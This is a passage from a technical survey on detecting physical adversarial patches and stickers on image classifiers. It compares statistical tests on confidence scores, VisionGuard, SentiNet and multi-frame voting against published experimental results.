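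The main practical advantage of KS is that the same critical values apply to any continuous clean distribution. Ramdas and colleagues show that this isn't true of the Wasserstein distance. In the lighting experiment by Schack and colleagues, for example, a distance of 0.01 would be large for the tennis racket, whose clean scores hardly varied, but unremarkable for the bottle, whose clean scores varied much more. An attack detector that uses the Wasserstein distance therefore needs a separate threshold for each object and condition, usually from a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the "clean" and "suspect" labels. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) proves how far apart two distributions must be for such a test to detect the difference reliably.

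Ramdas and colleagues also propose a version with universal critical values. It replaces each suspect score with the share of clean scores at or below it, then measures how far these shares are from evenly spread between 0 and 1. The suspect stop sign's scores would become 0, 0, 0.6, 1 and 1. But a score of 0.47 would also become 0, just as 0.87 does. This version therefore no longer measures how far the confidence fell, which was the reason for using the Wasserstein distance.

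### KS values for the vase

In the November 2019 version of their paper on the vase behind a sheet of Plexiglas, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero applied both measures to real recordings. They reported KS values for three scenes with the printed ImageNet (O) patch under the LED bulb, each compared with the clean vase. In all three, YOLOv2 found the vase in every frame, with and without the patch. The mean scores come from the later version of the paper:

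| Patch position and distance | Clean mean | ImageNet (O) mean | KS, clean against ImageNet (O) | White paper mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 5 inches | 0.928 | 0.934 | 0.498 | 0.931 |
| Centre, 5 inches | 0.928 | 0.938 | 0.664 | 0.915 |
| Right, 10 inches | 0.872 | 0.840 | 0.948 | 0.807 |

At 5 inches, the patch changed the mean confidence score by only 0.006 and 0.010, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic was 0.498 and 0.664. The patch slightly raised the scores, although Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero had trained it to hide the vase. A detector that checked only for a drop in confidence would have missed it.

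A large KS value with such a small shift means the scores within each scene hardly varied. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped with the same spread in both scenes, a KS of 0.664 and a shift of 0.010 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.005. With that standard deviation, a harmless nudge to the vase that shifted the scores by 0.01 would produce a KS of about 0.68.

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero were measuring how well patches work, not testing an attack detector, and they described these three scenes as the most similar to the baseline. A test of a detector would also need to show that harmless changes give lower KS values, but they gave no value for white paper or for one clean scene against another. Judging by the mean scores, white paper could have given KS values as high as the adversarial patch did. It changed the mean by 0.013 in the centre at 5 inches and by 0.065 on the right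 at 10 inches, both more than the patch did. White paper had the smaller effect only on the right at 5 inches, where it changed the mean by 0.003 and the patch changed it by 0.006.

Placement may also explain two of the three KS values. The clean vase always stood in the centre, so only the KS of 0.664 comes from matching positions. The comparisons for patches on the right also include the effect of moving the vase, which may be as large as the patch's. With white paper at 5 inches, the mean was 0.016 higher on the right (0.931) than in the centre (0.915).

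The experiment therefore shows that the distribution of scores can change clearly while every label stays the same. It doesn't show that an attack detector could distinguish the effect of an adversarial patch from that of a blank patch or a slight movement of the vase. KS values for repeated clean recordings and for white paper would help settle this. If pairs of clean recordings often reached 0.7, a value of 0.664 would not be suspicious.

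### A map of Wasserstein distances

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero also calculated Wasserstein distances between conditions and mapped them using multidimensional scaling, which places a point for each condition so that the distances between points match the calculated distances as closely as possible. Conditions with similar scores end up close together. The points were ordered mainly by how far the vase was from the Plexiglas.

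The mean scores are consistent with this. Under the LED, moving the clean vase from 5 to 10 inches lowered its mean score from 0.928 to 0.872. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never smaller than the difference between their means, so the distance between these two clean distributions is at least 0.056. By comparison, the ImageNet (O) patch changed the mean by at most 0.032 in the three scenes above. An attack detector that compared a patched vase at 10 inches with a clean one at 5 inches would therefore mostly measure the effect of moving the vase.

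Missing detections may account for part of the order. When YOLOv2 never found the vase in a scene, there was no distribution to compare, so the researchers filled the gap with a maximum distance between distributions. This happened more often as the vase moved back. Of the 16 patched scenes at each position along the range (four patches, two bulbs and two positions), YOLOv2 missed the vase entirely in 2 at 1 inch, 2 at 5 inches, 5 at 10 inches, 9 at 15 inches and 12 at 20 inches. Some of the pattern on the map could therefore come from the patch blocking the view at long range.

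The March 2020 revision omits the KS values and the map, and reports the mean confidence in each scene instead. It concludes that confidence doesn't clearly indicate how well a patch hides the vase. This doesn't rule out using the distribution of scores to detect a patch that fails to hide anything.

### How many independent frames are there?

The p-values above assume that every frame is an independent measurement. For two sets of at least 458 scores each, Wei and Dudley prove that a simple upper limit on the p-value holds:

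p ≤ 2 × exp(−n × D²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 500 gives D = 0.086. All three KS values for the vase are far above this, but consecutive frames of a still scene are not independent, so 500 of them contain less information than this calculation assumes.

A common correction uses the lag-1 autocorrelation r, which is the correlation between each score and the next. The effective sample size is

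n_eff = n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

For two recordings of 500 frames, this changes the critical value considerably:

| Lag-1 autocorrelation r | Effective frames per recording | KS needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 167 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 26 | 0.38 |
| 0.96 | 10 | 0.7 |

The last value comes from the exact formula. With ten scores per set, KS can only be a multiple of 0.1. A KS of 0.6 has a p-value of 0.052, slightly above the 5% level, and a KS of 0.7 has a p-value of 0.012. If the vase recordings contained only ten effective frames each, a KS of 0.948 would still be significant, but 0.498 and 0.664 would not.

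To be significant, a KS statistic of 0.498 needs roughly 15 effective frames per recording, 0.664 needs 9 and 0.948 needs 5. A recording of 500 frames has 15 effective ones when r is about 0.94, so even the weakest result holds up unless the frames are more strongly correlated than that. The test only detects whether the scores in two recordings differ, and a nudge to the vase could still be the cause.

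Lanzante tested the correction on artificial series and on daily temperatures from Central Park in New York. When he ignored the correlation between one day and the next, the KS test found differences that a more careful simulation did not support. On the artificial data, the error rate reached about 30 to 50% at levels of correlation that are fairly common in physical measurements. Using the effective sample size reduced it to about 5 to 10%, and most of the remaining errors were real differences that the test missed. On the daily temperatures, the error rates were about 25% without the correction and 15% with it. *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for spatially correlated data* (2009) found the same tendency in measurements taken at neighbouring places, where allowing for correlation always made the p-value larger.

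Lanzante recommends simulation over the effective sample size. The tester generates many pairs of artificial series with the same autocorrelation as the data and no real difference between them, and records how large KS gets. His published critical values assume that each value depends on the previous one plus random noise. This model may suit slow camera noise, but Lanzante warns that it fits cyclical data poorly. A flickering lamp produces a regular cycle, so the tester would need to simulate the flicker as well.

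A block bootstrap avoids choosing a model by resampling whole runs of consecutive frames, which keeps the correlation within each run. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) uses this approach to check one series against a theoretical distribution, so an attack detector that compares two recordings would need an adapted version. The method also assumes that the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. A lamp that is still warming up would violate this assumption.

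Filming for longer helps more than filming at a higher frame rate, which mostly adds nearly identical frames. At r = 0.96, a tester needs about 4,900 frames for an effective sample size of 100, which is nearly three minutes of video at 30 frames per second.

Exact p-values are also needed when the effective samples are small. Hodges found that the usual large-sample approximation was off by 9% and 23% in two cases with 12 scores in each set. Adding one score to one of the sets raised the errors to between 38% and 180%. Sets of slightly unequal size are common in this work because a model often misses the object in a few frames. *Efficient exact calculation of p-values of the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Kuiper tests* (Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev, 2026) gives a faster way to calculate the exact values, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

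### Frames without a detection

If a tester simply leaves out the frames in which the object detector missed the object, a patch that hides the object can appear to have done nothing. Two of the scenes with the Composite (CxO) patch under the LED show the problem:

| | Centre, 10 inches | Right, 15 inches |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a detection, clean | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Frames with a detection, patched | 27 of 500 | 479 of 500 |
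| Clean mean | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Patched mean, detected frames only | 0.870 | 0.878 |
| Patched mean, missed frames counted as 0 | 0.047 | 0.841 |

The patched vase's mean confidence scores at 10 and 15 inches leave out the frames in which the patch worked. At 10 inches, the patch hid the vase in 473 of 500 frames, but the mean score in the other 27 was almost the same as for the clean vase. At 15 inches, the patched vase appears to have higher confidence than the clean one.

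The simplest remedy is to give every missed frame a score of zero. At 10 inches, this makes the KS statistic at least 0.946 and the Wasserstein distance at least 0.825, so the attack is obvious. At 15 inches, the 21 zeros alone create a gap of only 0.042 between the cumulative distributions, which is below even the critical value for 500 independent frames. The Wasserstein distance at 15 inches is at least 0.031, which is larger than the difference of 0.006 between the mean scores of the detected frames.

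However, the model's confidence in a missed frame may have been above zero. With YOLOv2's objectness threshold of 0.5, a drop in objectness from 0.51 to 0.49 would turn a class score of 0.87 into 0. This can cause false alarms when the model doesn't reliably detect the clean object. YOLOv2 detected the clean vase in 298 of 500 frames at 15 inches under the halogen bulb. If it detected the vase in every frame of a repeat recording under the same conditions, KS between the two clean recordings would be at least 0.404. The tester can reduce this problem by saving the boxes below the reporting threshold and using their actual scores. The many identical zeros also break the assumption of a continuous distribution, which makes the standard KS p-values too large, but a permutation test remains valid.

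Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero used the maximum distance for scenes with no detections. This is reasonable, since a complete disappearance is a large change, but it creates a sharp jump between zero detections and one. With the ImageNet (O) patch in the centre under the halogen bulb at 15 inches, YOLOv2 found the vase in a single frame, with a score of 0.771, against a clean mean of 0.846. Comparing that score with the clean ones would give a fairly small distance, but if the model had missed the vase in that frame too, the distance would have been the maximum. The rule also doesn't affect the Composite patch at 10 inches, because 27 detections are enough to calculate an ordinary distance.

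It also gives an odd result for the clean vase at 1 inch under the LED. YOLOv2 never detected the vase in that setting, so any scene in which it did detect the vase would be at the maximum distance from this baseline, including one with a harmless piece of white paper.

It is probably better to test the detection rate separately and use KS or the Wasserstein distance only on the frames with a score. At 15 inches, this means comparing 479 detections out of 500 with 500 out of 500. If the frames were independent and the patch had no effect, the chance that all 21 misses would fall in one recording is less than one in a million. But the frames may not be independent, since one brief disturbance, such as a moving background, could cause 21 misses in a row. The tester should therefore check when the misses happened as well as how many there were.

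An attack detector that runs two tests has two chances to raise a false alarm. If each test uses a 5% significance level, the overall false-alarm rate could approach 10%. The tester could use 2.5% for each test to keep the overall rate at or below 5%.

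## Checking a single image by changing it and comparing the scores

Comparing two distributions requires many frames. When only one photograph is available, an attack detector can simulate different conditions, e.g., by brightening the picture, and run the classifier on both versions. If a change that wouldn't trouble a human driver moves the scores a lot, the object may be under attack. This approach needs no clean recording of the object because it compares the image with an altered copy, but someone still has to choose a threshold for the change in scores.

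### How VisionGuard compares two sets of scores

Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems*, introduced an attack detector of this kind called VisionGuard. It works in four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the image and save the softmax vector p, which contains one score for every class.
2. Change the image in a way that leaves its true class the same, such as brightening, rotating or compressing it.
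3. Run the classifier on the changed image and save the second softmax vector, q.
4. Measure how far apart p and q are, and flag the image if the result is above a threshold.

The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ over classes c of p_c × ln(p_c / q_c)

It is zero if the two vectors are identical, and it has no upper limit. Swapping p and q usually gives a different number, because the scores in the first vector serve as the weights. VisionGuard calculates both and keeps the smaller one:

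J = min( KL(p, q), KL(q, p) )

Suppose a classifier reads a stop sign with stickers as "speed limit 45", and brightening the picture changes the scores like this:

| | Speed limit 45 | Stop | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image, p | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Brightened image, q | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

KL(p, q) is 0.659 − 0.038 − 0.016 = 0.605, and KL(q, p) is −0.336 + 1.713 + 0.080 = 1.457, so J, the smaller of the two, is 0.605. The label is "speed limit 45" both times, but J is well above 0.43, a threshold that Kantaros and colleagues used. If a genuine speed limit sign started with the same scores and they changed to 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, J would be only 0.05.

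Keeping the smaller divergence is cautious because both must be large before VisionGuard flags an image. However, *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) mentions other researchers' finding that the larger divergence can work better.

### Results on physically attacked signs

Kantaros and colleagues tested VisionGuard on AdvNet, a set of smartphone photographs they took of US stop, yield and speed limit 35 signs. The set has 2,645 photographs of clean signs and 4,007 of signs with black and white stickers. The distance, angle and lighting vary. They placed the stickers using RP2, the method behind the altered stop sign, and attacked the same two classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN.

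With strong brightening, VisionGuard's AUROC was 89.43% on LISA-CNN. At a threshold of 0.43, it detected 80% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 19% of clean ones. On GTSRB-CNN, for which AdvNet has only stop signs, the AUROC was 97.81%. An older method, which checks how closely the output of the classifier's last hidden layer resembles its output for training images, had an AUROC of 81.56% on LISA-CNN.

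The stickers didn't work very well. LISA-CNN classified 32% of the stickered signs correctly and gave only 3.7% of the stickered stop signs the intended label, "speed limit 35". Kantaros and colleagues noticed that small changes in a sticker's size and position affected how well it worked. Failed attacks probably lower VisionGuard's detection rate, because a correct label is likely to stay the same when the image is brightened, but missing a failed attack does little harm.

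The reported false-alarm rate of 19% may also be slightly too low. In their tests on digital attacks, Kantaros and colleagues counted a clean image as attacked if the classifier misclassified it. LISA-CNN misclassified 17% of the clean images in AdvNet. If they applied the same rule to AdvNet, the 19% excludes those images, which were the hardest to classify.

A bigger gap is the lack of controls. According to the University of Pennsylvania, which hosts AdvNet, the clean signs have no stickers. The results therefore can't show whether VisionGuard responds only to adversarial stickers or would also flag a sign with an ordinary bumper sticker. Photographs of signs with plain black and white rectangles would have helped, as the blank paper did in the vase experiment.

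Kantaros and colleagues also ran VisionGuard on frames from the original RP2 road test, 33 of clean signs and 42 of attacked ones. The same threshold of 0.43 detected every attacked frame and flagged no clean ones. This is encouraging because the threshold was set on different photographs, but the 75 frames came from only a few drives towards a sign, so they provide much less evidence than 75 independent trials would.

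### Why brightening suits stickers and compression suits digital noise

VisionGuard's results depend heavily on how it changes the image. These are some of the AUROCs on AdvNet:

| Change to the image | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Brightening, level 90 | 79.95% | 93.93% |
| Brightening, level 200 | 89.43% | 97.81% |
| Rotation by 5 degrees | 78.18% | 90.76% |
| Rotation by 20 degrees | 71.20% | 92.61% |
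| JPEG compression, quality 92 | 66.37% | 86.21% |
| Shrinking from 32 to 31 pixels | 60.84% | 83.11% |
| Shrinking from 32 to 28 pixels | 51.32% | 33.34% |

JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of the noise from a digital attack, which typically changes many pixels by tiny amounts. With JPEG compression at the same quality, VisionGuard's AUROC against digital attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, ranged from 85.6% to 99.8%. A sticker is a large block of solid colour, so compression barely changes it.

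Brightening has a stronger effect on stickers. It turns the black stickers grey, but the light parts of the sign can only rise to the maximum pixel value, so the contrast between them shrinks. Kantaros and colleagues found that the stickers became less visible as the picture got brighter, and that the AUROC rose with each step in brightness on both classifiers.

The fading of black stickers can't be the whole explanation. Kaur and colleagues digitally pasted an adversarial patch onto ImageNet pictures to make the classifier ResNet-50 output "toaster", and strong brightening detected the patched pictures with an AUROC of 93.5%. Brightening may also work because it takes the picture outside the range of lighting for which the attacker optimised the pattern. Nothing in RP2's objective keeps the wrong label stable in a picture that is far brighter than any normal photograph.

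### Simulated changes and real ones

Shrinking the image is the closest of these changes to moving the camera back, and it gave some of the worst results. VisionGuard shrinks the picture and fills the border with black pixels, so the classifier receives a small, sharp sign surrounded by black. When a real camera moves away, it records more of the road around the sign. The software then usually crops the image to the sign and enlarges it to the classifier's input size, so the classifier receives a blurry sign that fills the frame.

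For the most extreme shrinking, the AUROC on GTSRB-CNN was 3.36%. An AUROC this far below 50% means that the scores of clean signs nearly always changed more than those of attacked signs. A likely reason is that the classifier gives roughly the same scores to every picture that is almost entirely black. Clean signs probably start with more confident scores, so their scores would change more. Reversing the rule, so that a small change counts as suspicious, would turn 3.36% into 96.64%, but it would be unwise to rely on that without knowing why it works.

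Real light also differs from brightening an image on a computer. Doubling the light on a sign doubles the light reflected by both the stickers and the paint around them, so the ratio between the two stays the same until the camera's sensor saturates. Software that adds a fixed amount to every pixel changes the ratio. If a sticker has a pixel value of 20 and the letter next to it has a value of 200, adding 50 to both changes the ratio from 1 to 10 to about 1 to 3.6. Shining a lamp on the sign therefore might not weaken the stickers as the software does. A real lamp can also cause glare, and a camera with automatic exposure would partly cancel out the extra light. The coloured-lamp experiment by Schack and colleagues showed how large such differences can be.

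Changing an image unrealistically may help a detector find attacks. If attackers optimise their patterns to survive plausible lighting and distances, a perfect simulation of those conditions would reveal very little. But because the changes are unrealistic, VisionGuard's results don't show how the classifier's confidence in an attacked sign varies as a car approaches or as the sun goes down. A threshold set on artificially brightened images is also no use for scores recorded in real sunlight.

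### Mahalanobis and entropy-based attack detectors

Kaur and colleagues compared VisionGuard with two attack detectors that other researchers had designed mainly for digital attacks. The first uses the Mahalanobis distance, following a method from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). It ignores the confidence scores and looks at the outputs f of each layer inside the network. From the training images, it calculates the average output μ for each class and a matrix Σ that describes how the outputs normally vary. For a new image, it finds the class with the smallest value of

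(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

This is a squared distance measured in units of each output's usual variation. If one output usually varies by 0.1 and another by 1, a difference of 0.5 in the first counts as much as a difference of 5 in the second. The method also changes the image slightly to move it closer to the nearest class before measuring the final distance, and combines the results from all the layers in a weighted sum.

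On AdvNet, the Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of 81.2% for LISA-CNN and 79.9% for GTSRB-CNN, well below VisionGuard's 89.43% and 97.81%. At an 80% detection rate for LISA-CNN, the Mahalanobis method's false-alarm rate was about 45%, compared with 19% for VisionGuard.

The entropy-based method cleans up the image and checks whether the label changes. It calculates the entropy of the pixel values, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels at brightness level i. The entropy is 0 for an image in one flat shade and 8 if all 256 levels are equally common. Depending on the entropy, the method reduces the number of brightness levels and sometimes also blurs the image. It doesn't use confidence scores, so it would miss an attack like the one in the worked example, where the score fell from 0.98 to 0.50 but the label stayed the same.

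Kaur and colleagues set up all three methods on AdvNet and then tried them on new smartphone videos of the same kinds of sign. They also combined the verdicts from several frames by majority vote, but these are the results for single frames, with the detection rate first and the false-alarm rate second:

| Classifier and sign | VisionGuard | Mahalanobis | Entropy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, stop | 97.3% / 12.6% | 83.7% / 2.6% | 92.7% / 13.2% |
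| LISA-CNN, speed limit 35 | 95.8% / 14.6% | 82.2% / 28.0% | 34.0% / 51.8% |
| LISA-CNN, yield | 86.3% / 7.4% | 34.0% / 38.2% | 68.5% / 4.2% |
| GTSRB-CNN, stop | 77.2% / 14.2% | 48.5% / 26.2% | 86.0% / 8.8% |

VisionGuard was the most consistent, although the entropy-based method did better on GTSRB-CNN. The Mahalanobis method flagged clean yield signs more often than attacked ones, and the entropy-based method did the same with speed limit signs. Kaur and colleagues suggest that the Mahalanobis result may be due to the method's assumption that each layer's outputs follow a bell-shaped distribution.

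VisionGuard's thresholds also behaved differently on the new videos. On GTSRB-CNN, the chosen threshold of 0.78 had given a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 4% on AdvNet, but on the videos the rates were 77.2% and 14.2%. On LISA-CNN, both rates were better than on AdvNet. One reason may be that the stickers worked better in the videos, where the classifier read only 1.6% of the attacked stop signs correctly. Since the signs and the attack method were the same in both tests, I would expect larger differences on unfamiliar signs. <br>

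VisionGuard is also fast. It took 0.018 seconds per image on a server processor, compared with 0.023 seconds for the Mahalanobis method and 0.049 for the entropy-based one.

### Earlier and later tests for digital noise

Several related methods use the same softmax scores or logits, but their main results come from digital attacks. The simplest uses one softmax vector from the unchanged image. Correctly classified images tend to have different softmax distributions from unfamiliar ones, and *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) applies this observation to attacked images. One way to compare the distributions is to compute the KL divergence between each softmax vector and a uniform distribution over all classes. This divergence is large when the classifier is confident.

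A test that uses only the unchanged image's scores is unlikely to catch a strong physical attack. In the worked example, the stickered stop sign and the genuine speed limit sign both start with scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so such a test can't distinguish them. Their scores differ only after the images are brightened.

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) had already compared scores before and after a change to the image. Its method reduces the number of colours or smooths the picture, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood. It then adds up the absolute differences between the two softmax vectors, giving a number from 0 to 2. For the stickered stop sign, the sum would be 0.48 + 0.44 + 0.04 = 0.96. The method tries several changes and keeps the largest result, whereas VisionGuard makes one change and keeps the smaller of two divergences.

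Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so that about 5% of them would exceed it. This is an advantage over VisionGuard, which needs examples of attacks because it sets its threshold from an ROC curve. The detection rate was 98% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 85% on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The ImageNet figure is an average across attacks. The method caught every example of some attacks, but only 43% of those from the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack.

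The ImageNet threshold was 1.21 on a scale with a maximum of 2. The scores for roughly one clean photograph in 20 changed by more than that, so ordinary images can evidently be very sensitive to smoothing. The best-performing median filter covered only 2 by 2 pixels, which is enough to remove isolated altered pixels but not a sticker.

Another approach adds random noise and watches the logits. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, make many noisy copies of an image and measure how the gap between the predicted class y and each other class z changes:

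g = [ logit z − logit y ] with noise − [ logit z − logit y ] without noise

Suppose the logits for an attacked sign are 5 for "speed limit 45" and 4 for "stop", a gap of −1, and the average gap over the noisy copies is −0.3. The noise has moved the sign 0.7 towards "stop". If genuine speed limit signs move by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, this sign's shift is three standard deviations above the average. The method flags an image if the shift towards any class, measured in standard deviations, exceeds that class's threshold. That class is also a good guess at the true label.

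In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth and colleagues report detecting 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of about 1% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 levels on CIFAR-10 and 2 out of 255 on ImageNet. They argue that such attacks fit the exact pixels of one image too closely, so noise partly undoes them. This argument seems weaker for printed patterns, which attackers often optimise to survive camera noise. The result didn't hold up even for digital attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that other researchers exposed flaws in the test with an attack designed for it.

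### Pasting the suspicious region onto other images

SentiNet (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) detects attacks by relying on the fact that a good adversarial patch works almost anywhere. It first uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map from the network's gradients, to find the parts of the image that contributed most to the predicted label. Because the heat map may include harmless objects, SentiNet also makes maps for other plausible labels and removes the areas they share with the first map.

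It then pastes the remaining region onto about 100 clean test images and counts how many get the suspicious label. A patch that makes the classifier output "toaster" should do so on most of the images, while a piece of banana should not.

A large region could change the label just by covering the object underneath. SentiNet therefore pastes the same shape again, filled with random noise or another meaningless pattern, and records the classifier's average confidence. The noise is a control, like the white paper in the vase experiment. If confidence stays high with the noise but the original region fools the classifier, the region's content is responsible, not its size. SentiNet plots how often the region fools the classifier against the average confidence with the noise. It fits a curve around the points for clean images and flags any image that falls too far outside it, so it needs no examples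 of attacks.

Chou and colleagues tested this with a printed "toaster" patch, filming a banana with and without the patch beside it in various positions. The classifier VGG-16 classified all 610 clean frames correctly and all 541 patched frames incorrectly. SentiNet had a detection rate of 93.7% and a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. On digitally pasted patches, the rates were 98.5% and 4.8%. The real camera therefore made the task harder, though the filmed test used only one object and one patch.

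The method is less suited to an attack that covers the whole object, such as the RP2 poster. The suspicious region would be the entire sign, and noise of the same size would hide whatever was underneath, as would a large harmless region. Hiding attacks are also a problem because there may be no wrong label to trace back to a region. SentiNet is also slow for use in a moving car. Chou and colleagues estimate that it takes about 2.5 seconds per image, over 100 times as long as VisionGuard took on different hardware.

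### Uncertainty in every pixel

A segmentation model assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel, so a single street photograph yields a whole map of softmax vectors. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, use these maps to detect attacks without altering the image or running the model again. They calculate three measures of uncertainty for each pixel, where p₁ is the highest score and p₂ the second highest:

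- entropy: −Σ p_c × ln(p_c)
- variation ratio: 1 − p₁
- probability margin: 1 − p₁ + p₂

For a pixel with scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80, one minus the top score is 0.3, and one minus the gap between the top two scores is 0.5. All three rise as the model becomes less certain. The method averages each measure over the image and appends the mean score for every class. A second, much simpler model classifies this list of numbers as normal or abnormal. Maag and Fischer tried versions trained only on clean images, a version also trained on one kind of attack and used to detect others, and a threshold on the mean entropy alone.

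The tests covered several digital attacks, including patches optimised over many views, on street scenes from German cities and on everyday photographs. Average detection accuracy reached 100% in the best cases. Patches may be easier to catch in segmentation than in classification because a small patch can disturb the labels of a much larger area. If a patch affects the labels of only a few pixels, however, averaging uncertainty over the whole image would dilute the signal. Rain or an unfamiliar street could also raise the average uncertainty without any attack.

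The physical tests of VisionGuard and SentiNet used older and mostly small networks. LISA-CNN, for example, classifies images of 32 by 32 pixels into 17 types of sign. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that many systems now share large image encoders such as CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and inherit their weaknesses. CLIP can classify a picture by scoring it against a list of written labels, and a softmax over those scores gives the vector VisionGuard needs. The threshold would need to be reset, since Kaur and colleagues used values from 0.43 on LISA-CNN to 3.6 on ResNet-50. The best change to the image might also be different.

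## Combining evidence from many frames

A car's camera can record a few hundred frames of a stop sign in the several seconds it takes to approach it. An attack detector can judge each frame separately and combine the decisions by voting, or it can treat the frames as one batch and test whether their confidence scores match the distribution for clean images.

### Voting with VisionGuard*

VisionGuard checks a single frame by comparing a classifier's scores before and after a change to the image. Kaur and colleagues added a majority vote and called the result VisionGuard*. For each new frame, it collects VisionGuard's results for that frame and the T frames before it, and flags the object if at least half of them are "attacked". The vote takes about 10 microseconds, so almost all the computing time is spent checking the frames. The vote also works with any other single-image attack detector.

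Read literally, the published formula adds up T + 1 verdicts but divides by T. With T = 10, five flags out of 11 would be enough. That is slightly less than half, so false alarms would be a little more likely.

The method assumes that every frame in the window shows the same object. In the experiments, the object detector YOLOv3 picked out the frames that contained a sign, and VisionGuard* skipped the rest. A hiding attack that also fooled YOLOv3 would therefore leave no frames for the vote.

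### How many frames does a vote need?

Kaur and colleagues prove a condition under which the vote is more accurate than a single frame. Suppose VisionGuard judges each frame correctly with probability p, where p is above 0.5, and its errors on different frames are independent. Let Y be the number of correct verdicts among L frames. Its expected value is Lp, and the vote can go wrong only if Y is L/2 or less. Y must then fall short of its expected value by at least

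t = Lp − L/2 = L(2p − 1) / 2

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of L independent variables, each between 0 and 1, lands that far from its expected value:

P(|Y − Lp| ≥ t) ≤ 2 × exp(−2t² / L)

Substituting t gives

P(the vote is wrong) ≤ 2 × exp(−L(2p − 1)² / 2)

A single frame is wrong with probability 1 − p. The vote is certain to do better if the right-hand side is smaller than that, and taking logarithms turns this into a condition on L:

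L > 2[ln 2 − ln(1 − p)] / (2p − 1)²

For p = 0.6 the right-hand side is 80.5, so 81 frames are enough. For p = 0.9 it is 9.4, so 10 frames are enough. (A figure caption in the paper gives 40.24 and 4.69, about half of what the formula yields.)

If the errors are independent, a vote can beat a single frame with far fewer frames. With p = 0.6, a vote of three frames is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. With 81 frames, the vote is right about 97% of the time, whereas the theorem guarantees only that it is right more than 60% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution between 0 and 1, so it is loose for any particular one.

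The theorem has a single p, but an attack detector needs two. On attacked signs, p is the detection rate, and on clean signs it is one minus the false-alarm rate. Both must be above 0.5 for voting to help. If either is below 0.5, a longer window makes the vote more likely to be wrong on that type of sign.

### Voting on videos of real signs

Kaur and colleagues shot their smartphone videos of clean and stickered signs in daytime, at 30 frames per second. The videos lasted about 12 seconds on average and started about 15 metres from the sign. The results are averages over five videos per sign. This table shows how often VisionGuard* classified a frame correctly as the window grew:

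| Classifier and sign | One frame | T = 3 | T = 10 | T = 30 | All past frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, clean stop | 87.4% | 89.0% | 88.6% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| LISA-CNN, clean speed limit 35 | 85.4% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| LISA-CNN, clean yield | 92.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN, attacked stop | 97.3% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| LISA-CNN, attacked speed limit 35 | 95.8% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
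| LISA-CNN, attacked yield | 86.3% | 88.5% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 83.3% |
| GTSRB-CNN, clean stop | 85.8% | 89.8% | 91.4% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| GTSRB-CNN, attacked stop | 77.2% | 81.0% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 97.2% |

Voting across frames improved the results in nearly every row of the table. The largest gain was for attacked stop signs on GTSRB-CNN, where the detection rate rose by 20 percentage points. The share of clean yield signs correctly identified as clean rose from 92.6% to 100%, which eliminated false alarms on those signs.

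Attacked yield signs are the exception. The detection rate rose from 86.3% to 90.2%, then fell to 83.3% when the vote included every past frame. There were only five videos, so a mostly wrong vote in one of them could explain the whole drop. The stickers were also less reliable on this sign, as LISA-CNN still classified 22.3% of the attacked yield frames correctly, compared with less than 2% for the other two signs. VisionGuard is more likely to pass a frame in which the stickers don't work, and if those frames came early in the video, they would have affected the vote until the end. Kaur and colleagues mention giving more weight to frames taken closer to the sign as a possible remedy.

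Voting did more harm when the single-frame verdicts were usually wrong. The entropy-based method detected 34% of attacked speed limit frames without voting, 26.6% with voting at T = 30, and 11.2% with voting over all past frames. Its accuracy on clean speed limit signs also fell, from 48.2% to 40.4%. On attacked stop signs, however, voting raised its detection rate from 92.7% to 100%.

The Mahalanobis method's results were just as uneven. On speed limit signs, voting over all past frames raised its accuracy from 82.2% to 99.2% for attacked signs and from 72% to 99.2% for clean ones. On attacked yield signs, its accuracy stayed at about a third regardless of window size. A tester therefore needs to measure single-frame accuracy for every type of sign before adding a vote, because an average over all signs could hide a type for which voting lowers accuracy.

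### Frames that share the same mistake

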